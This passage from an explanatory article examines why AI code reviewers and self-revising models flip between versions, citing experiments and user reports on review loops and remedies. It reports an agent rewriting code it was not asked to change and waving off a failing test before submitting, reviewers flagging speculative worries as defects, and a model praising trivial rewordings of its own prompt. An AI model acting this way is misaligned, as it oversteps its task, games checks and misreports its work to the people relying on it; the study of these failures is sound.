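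The prompt also must not accumulate a history that changes the rates. In a chat, the model sees every earlier answer and objection, and after two reversals it may become harder or easier to persuade. A review tool that sends only the current file meets this condition much better, provided that the short test used the same kind of prompt. A test that shows the model its answer as its own would make such a reviewer look more stable than it is, because in daily use the reviewer sees only a line of code with no stated author.

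Even then, a tester should run some sequences to the end and count the consecutive switches on each question. Following twenty questions for ten rounds would take 200 calls and would reveal the mistake in the half-and-half example.

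## Repeated revision and review: long runs and reports from use

Some experiments feed a model's output back to it ten times or more, which is long enough for sustained alternation to appear. The text may settle, with each new version matching the last. It may drift, changing every round without repeating an earlier version. Or it may return to an earlier version, as a two-cycle does every second round. Telling drift from return requires comparing versions at least two rounds apart, but the long experiments mostly compare neighbouring versions.

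### Settling, drifting and returning

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each, always starting from its latest version. It measured the change in each round as the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the text. At temperature zero, this figure fell from 5.9% in the first round to 0.03% in the last. At the default temperature, it fell toward a floor of about 0.7%, and the gap above that floor shrank by roughly 60% per round.

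Large two-cycles can't have been common, because they would have kept the average change high. Small ones could have gone undetected at the 0.7% floor. In an abstract of 1,200 characters, 0.7% is about eight characters, enough to change "method" to "approach". If GPT-5.5 made that change in one round and undid it in the next, the distance between neighbouring versions would stay at the floor, just as it would if GPT-5.5 made a different small change each time.

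The same figures show that chance affects whether GPT-5.5 edits an abstract. At the default temperature, GPT-5.5 left 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged in at least one round, but only 28 in the last round. So it edited 19 abstracts in the last round that it had left unchanged in an earlier one. After an unchanged round the next prompt is identical, so only chance can explain why GPT-5.5 starts editing again. It did so for four abstracts even at temperature zero.

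The texts probably settled partly because GPT-5.5 had instructions to revise only for "a genuine improvement", keep any sentence that was already optimal and avoid swapping synonyms.

Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, used a blunter prompt. They gave four models 50 problems each in code, mathematics and idea generation, and ran every conversation for 12 turns. From the second turn on, the model saw only its own last output and an instruction such as "This code can be better. Improve it." In some conversations the instruction was more specific, such as to make the code faster.

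The results differed by task. On mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.9% correct to 40.5%. When asked for ideas, it mostly repeated itself by the last turn, where fewer than 8.4% of its phrases were new. Code got worse. When models had to make their code faster, 90% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs passed their tests in the first turn, but the stronger models' pass rates often fell to nearly zero by the fourth. The models no longer had the original task, so they could drop a requirement that the tests still checked.

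A pass rate can reveal some two-cycles. A model that alternated between a working program and a broken one would pass every second turn, so a rate that stays near zero rules this out for most problems. Javaji and colleagues also measured how far the meaning of each answer had moved from the first answer and from the previous one. If a model alternated between its first answer and another, the distance from the first would alternately rise and fall. But switching between `var` and the written-out type would hardly change either distance, because the two lines mean the same thing.

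*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) reports the longest runs. Six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In each round, the model read its current prompt, drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted a new version or declared that it was finished. Each model did nine runs, normally of up to 20 versions each.

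Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each declared themselves finished in all nine of their runs, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did so once. Stroganov extended one of its other runs to 101 versions, and GPT-4o still had not stopped. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new in a typical round. Between versions 49 and 50, for instance, GPT-4o kept all eight sections and changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", then called the result a remarkable evolution.

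To check whether such changes had any effect, Stroganov generated one answer under the old prompt and one under the new, then had the same model pick the better answer without telling it which was which. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. For GPT-4o, all 20 verdicts changed with the order, so none of the sampled changes produced a detectable improvement. They may still have made a small difference, which a judge with a strong positional bias would miss. GPT-5.1 did worse, with its new prompt losing to the old one in 8 of 18 comparisons and winning in 3.

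The clearest return to an earlier state came from Gemini 3 Pro, in a run where it was told to make itself happier. Gemini gave itself a new persona in nearly every version and criticised the previous one. It described itself as a Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and each time it became a Gardener in the next version, once because a tapestry "is dead" and does not grow. It was also a Prism three times and a Resonator three times. Gemini cycled through several options rather than alternating between two, and it repeated the themes but not the exact text.

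The table shows what each measure would record if a model alternated between two versions forever.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | What a two-cycle would produce |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's abstracts | each version with the one before | a steady distance, as endless new edits would |
| Javaji and colleagues | the meaning of each answer with the previous one and the first | a steady distance from the previous answer; a rising and falling distance from the first, if the first is part of the cycle |
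| Stroganov | the words in each prompt with those in the one before | a steady overlap, as constant rewording would |
| Wang and colleagues' paraphrases | each text with the one two rounds earlier | a near-perfect match |

GPT-4o could therefore have returned to earlier wording many times across its 101 versions without the overlap figures showing it. The Gemini loop is visible only because the personas had names.

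### Reviewers that keep finding something

Unlike a model polishing its own text, a code reviewer is asked to report problems. It can stop only by reporting none, which several studies suggest is difficult for models.

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A single review produced 9.3 findings on average, of which 2.6 were planted errors and 5.2 were false (the rest were duplicates). In one version, the reviewer then asked the author questions, got answers and reviewed again. This raised the average totals to 3.0 planted errors and 8.5 false findings, or about nine more false findings for each additional planted error.

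Song attributes this to pressure to find something new once the obvious errors are gone, but his figures allow a simpler explanation. A reviewer that raises a few false alarms in every round, with no extra pressure, would also produce worse results in later rounds because fewer real errors remain. The second round added 3.2 to 4.5 false findings, depending on what the reviewer could see, fewer than the 5.2 in a first review.

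Nobody corrected the texts between Song's two rounds, so the reviewer could not undo its own advice. MCR-Bench, a collection of 2,269 review tasks from public software projects, has the same limit. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the collection to test seven models. The code changes between rounds, but human developers made those changes months or years earlier in response to human reviewers.

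MCR-Bench does show how models lose track of a review. The largest group, 32.5% of all false findings, concerned faults that the developers had already fixed. Another 27.8% came from what Zheng and colleagues call over-reviewing, in which a model presents an optional suggestion or a speculative worry as a defect. A further 12.1% ignored the language version in use, as a model would if it recommended `var` to a team whose compiler doesn't support it.

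A reviewer that reports a fixed fault again is still asking for the same thing, so this is not a reversal. Suggesting a change to code that was already correct is closer to a reversal. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan, İçöz and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 164 correct programs. When the prompt described the program's purpose, GPT-4o called the program correct only 42% of the time, and its suggested code was broken in 10% of cases. Without the description, the share of correct programs that received a broken suggestion reached 24.8%.

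The remaining cases matter more for back-and-forth switching. GPT-4o judged 58% of the correct programs incorrect but broke at most 10%, so for at least 48% it rejected a working program and supplied another that also worked. If a programmer accepted the new code and asked for another review, a reviewer with the same tendency could object again. Cihan and colleagues ran only one round, so their results don't show whether GPT-4o would then suggest going back to the original.

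### Searching only one side for faults

Asking for faults in the current version can create a change bias even when all of the reviewer's remarks are accurate. Suppose a reviewer searching the written-out type for faults would find one, repetition, and count it as a loss of 2. Searching `var`, the reviewer would also find one, the hidden type, and count it as a loss of 2.5. A reviewer that searched both would prefer the written-out type by 0.5.

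But the reviewer is told to review the line in the file. When the line has the written-out type, the reviewer finds a loss of 2 for it and lists none for `var`, so it recommends `var`. When the line has `var`, the reviewer finds a loss of 2.5 for it and lists none for the written-out type, so it recommends going back. In the bonus model, the proposal's bonus equals the loss from the faults that nobody looked for in it.

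Unlike a fixed bonus, this kind of bias can persist even when one option is much better than the other. If the hidden type counted as a loss of 10, a wholly one-sided reviewer would still recommend `var` whenever it saw the written-out type, because it would see a drawback in the written-out type and none in `var`. The switching ends only when the reviewer can find no fault in one version, or none that it thinks worth reporting. Real reviewers probably know something about the drawbacks of what they propose, so their searches are seldom this one-sided.

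Gemini's personas fit this account well, since each new one began with criticism of the last and none of itself. So does the difference between the two revision experiments. GPT-5.5 was allowed to leave a sentence alone and soon mostly did, whereas the models that Javaji and colleagues tested were told in every turn that their work could be better. But those experiments used different models and tasks, so the wording may not be the cause. Permission also isn't always enough, since Cihan and colleagues told GPT-4o to return correct code unchanged and it still objected to more than half of the correct code.

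Undoing a change can look like the same fault when it is not. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) had nine models repair bugs in real software. When a model reached the relevant code, a simulated user inserted a small, plausible edit that was incompatible with a correct repair, and sent a message about it. The edits lowered the share of bugs fixed by an average of 7.7 percentage points.

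In a sample of runs, GPT-5.5 removed or replaced the user's last edit 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 80%. They were undoing someone else's change, and they had a good reason to, because the tests could not pass with it in place. Other models often left the edit alone. Among failed runs on bugs the model could otherwise fix, 63.3% ended with the user's wrong code still active.

The simulated user could also restore the same edit, up to three times in all. A file might then alternate several times between the model's version and the user's, although neither side's preference had changed. Anyone who saw only the file's contents would record a two-cycle. A team can produce the same pattern if two programmers, or two review tools, consistently favor different rules about `var`.

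Tan and colleagues also tried harmless edits, which changed the average success rate by only 0.1 points, so the interruption itself did little damage. The success rate doesn't measure whether the models left the harmless edits in place, which a test of change bias would need to count.

### Reports from use

In an online discussion of AI code reviewers, one programmer says that a reviewer found a bug and recommended a reasonable fix. After the programmer made the change, the reviewer recommended against it and suggested restoring the old code. Out of curiosity, the programmer restored it and received the original recommendation again. The programmer says this happened many times and led to a decision to run reviews only on request instead of automatically.

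The programmer ran a small version of the right test by restoring the old code, since the reviewer objected to each version while it was in the file. A single review of each version could still mislead, because a reviewer that objected at random to half the code it saw would object three times in a row one time in eight.

In a second story, a presenter at a company demonstration accepted a tool's suggestion, and in the next round the tool suggested undoing it. The presenter explained that the tool had thought further and noticed its mistake, and accepted that suggestion too. The tool then made its first suggestion again. The person telling the story proposes instead that the original code looked like a slip in a common pattern, and that the common pattern, once in place, looked like a common mistake. This explanation describes a one-sided search, but it is only a guess.

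*Agent Review feature gets stuck in review loop*, a user's post on the support forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a related problem. The tool applied a fix, and the next review reported that the user had deleted the tool's changes. Fixing that led to the same report again. The tool seems to have failed to identify which version was its own.

None of these accounts includes the code, the prompts and the full comments, so an outsider can't check them. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* documents a run in more detail. The company, which sells software-security tools, had one AI agent write a secure procedure for changing a user's email address and several others review it. The agent built the procedure correctly but left open an older route that skipped the check.

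The security reviewer noticed the open route. The agent then blocked every request on that route that contained an email address, which broke other parts of the program that sent the address for harmless reasons. It fixed those parts in the next round, and four reviewers then reported that the route was open again. The run ended after three rounds and about half an hour, with 37 findings, 7 of them serious enough to block release.

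The fault went away and came back, so this is a reversal, but three rounds are too few to show a lasting cycle. Contrast Security blames contradictory instructions. The agent received a single list in which one reviewer asked for the program to reject the email address, another for it to strip the address out and a third for it to ignore the address. Most of the company's other runs ended normally.

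Such reports show that reversals happen and that people sometimes accept them without noticing, but they are very little help in estimating how often. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* shows the scale of use. If one review in 100,000 belonged to a sequence like the ones above, 60 million reviews would include 600 such reviews, enough to fill many discussions. People who never see a reversal have no reason to post about it, and people who see one comment at a time may miss it. In the same discussion as the first story, another programmer calls one of the criticised tools pretty good and says almost none of its comments are wrong.

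The reports also don't establish the cause, but a team with this problem can investigate it. Chance is at least part of the cause if repeated reviews of an unchanged file give different answers, but it is a poor explanation if the reviewer objects to both versions every time. The team can test whether lost context matters by giving the reviewer the earlier comment and the reason for it. They may also find conflicts within the standing instructions or between the comments of several reviewers.

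A reviewer may also be reading old code. *ai code review patterns*, a programmer's published notes, describes a complaint about a hard-coded account number that the author had removed two changes earlier. According to the notes, this often happens when a pull request contains several changes, because the reviewer looks at an earlier snapshot.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Recording past decisions is an obvious remedy for lost context. GitHub (2026) reports that since August 2026 people have been able to give a reason when they dismiss a comment from Copilot's reviewer, but it gives no figures on whether this reduces repeated comments. In the notes, the programmer recommends explaining the fix in a code comment, but also reports no test of whether this helps.

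The indirect evidence is mixed. In Song's experiment, a second reviewer that saw the earlier questions and answers made fewer false findings than one that started afresh, but still more than a single review. The models in MCR-Bench still reported fixed faults as new, even though they could read the whole discussion. In Stroganov's experiment, each version came with a note for the next on what had changed and why, and Gemini used these notes to explain what was wrong with its last persona. A note about the latest change can give a reviewer something to argue against. A list of every option already tried, with the reasons for and against each, would address the problem more directly, but it would also help preserve a wrong decision.

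Removing the role labels addresses the one-sided search. The tool presents both versions as plain alternatives, prompts the judge for the faults of each, repeats the question in the opposite order, and changes the file only if the new version wins both times. Stroganov's blind comparison comes closest to testing this rule, although he compared the answers that the prompts produced, and only after the runs had ended. The rule would have rejected the new version in all 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons and in 15 of GPT-5.1's 18, but accepted it in 7 of Claude Opus 4.5's 10. It would probably have ended the long GPT-4o run at the start. However, the rule locks in the current version whenever the judge's positional bias is stronger than its preference.

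None of these studies tested a switching margin, the simple model's rule that a proposal must win by more than the change bias. The AI company Imbue came close to this in *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), an experiment in which one agent wrote a repair, a second reviewed it and a third acted on the review. The reviewer raised issues in 8 of 15 repairs that already passed every test, mostly to ask for more tests, and one of the 15 got worse after the third agent acted.

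Telling the third agent to fix issues only when confident, instead of just to "fix the issues", eliminated the worst failures when that agent was Claude Sonnet. It made little difference with Claude Opus, which had already caused less damage. Like a margin, the new instruction sets a higher threshold for making a change, but it relies on the model's own confidence. That confidence may be unreliable in some models, since GPT-4o called a change of adjectives a remarkable evolution. In Stroganov's runs, GPT-4o adopted 96% of its drafts, while Claude Opus 4.5 adopted 28% and always stopped. Rejecting drafts and stopping went together in those runs, but six models are too few to show that rejecting drafts makes a model stop.

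Imbue also found that Sonnet changed 46 lines on average when it received the reviewer's full reasoning and 19 when it received a summary. A record of past decisions might therefore work better if it is short, at least for weaker models.

An outside test is the strongest remedy where one exists, because its result doesn't depend on which version is current. Anthropic says its code reviewer checks each suspected fault against how the code behaves before posting a comment. But a failed test has to be able to block a change. In one of Imbue's runs, Sonnet rewrote rounding code it hadn't been asked to change, and when a test failed, it treated the failure as unrelated and submitted the code.

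Tests also can't settle the choice between two versions that both pass, which was the case for at least 48% of the correct programs in the study by Cihan and colleagues and is always the case with `var`. For questions of style, a fixed rule that the team has agreed on takes the place of a test.

For ordinary polishing, *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* proposes stopping once the text has changed very little for a few rounds. With thresholds of 2% of characters and 3% of the word count for two rounds in a row, GPT-5.5's abstracts reached that point after two or three rounds on average. The rule would also end a two-cycle between similar versions, but not one between very different versions, so a tool also needs a fixed limit on rounds to stop the revision whatever the cause.

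In Song's experiment, reviews limited to one round were better at finding errors than longer ones. Combining three separate first reviews, and keeping only the findings that at least two shared, worked slightly better still. This scored 0.393 on a scale that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 0.376 for one review and 0.303 for a two-round review with questions. Voting removes random false alarms, but all three reviewers would share a consistent change bias, so the findings it caused would pass the vote.

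A run can reach its round limit before the work is finished. If a reviewer alternates between two versions and the tool accepts every change, the file ends up as the second version after three rounds and the original after four, regardless of which is better. Contrast Security recommends passing a run to a person if the number of serious findings doesn't fall from one round to the next. That would catch this two-cycle, because each round produces one new complaint. The company's other warning sign, the same finding in two consecutive rounds, would miss it, because consecutive complaints in a two-cycle are opposites.

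A tool can catch exact returns to an earlier version with less work by storing every version it has accepted and asking a person before it restores one. This check would have stopped the reviewer in the `var` example at its second recommendation, but it would have missed Gemini's repeated returns to the Weaver because the wording was different each time.
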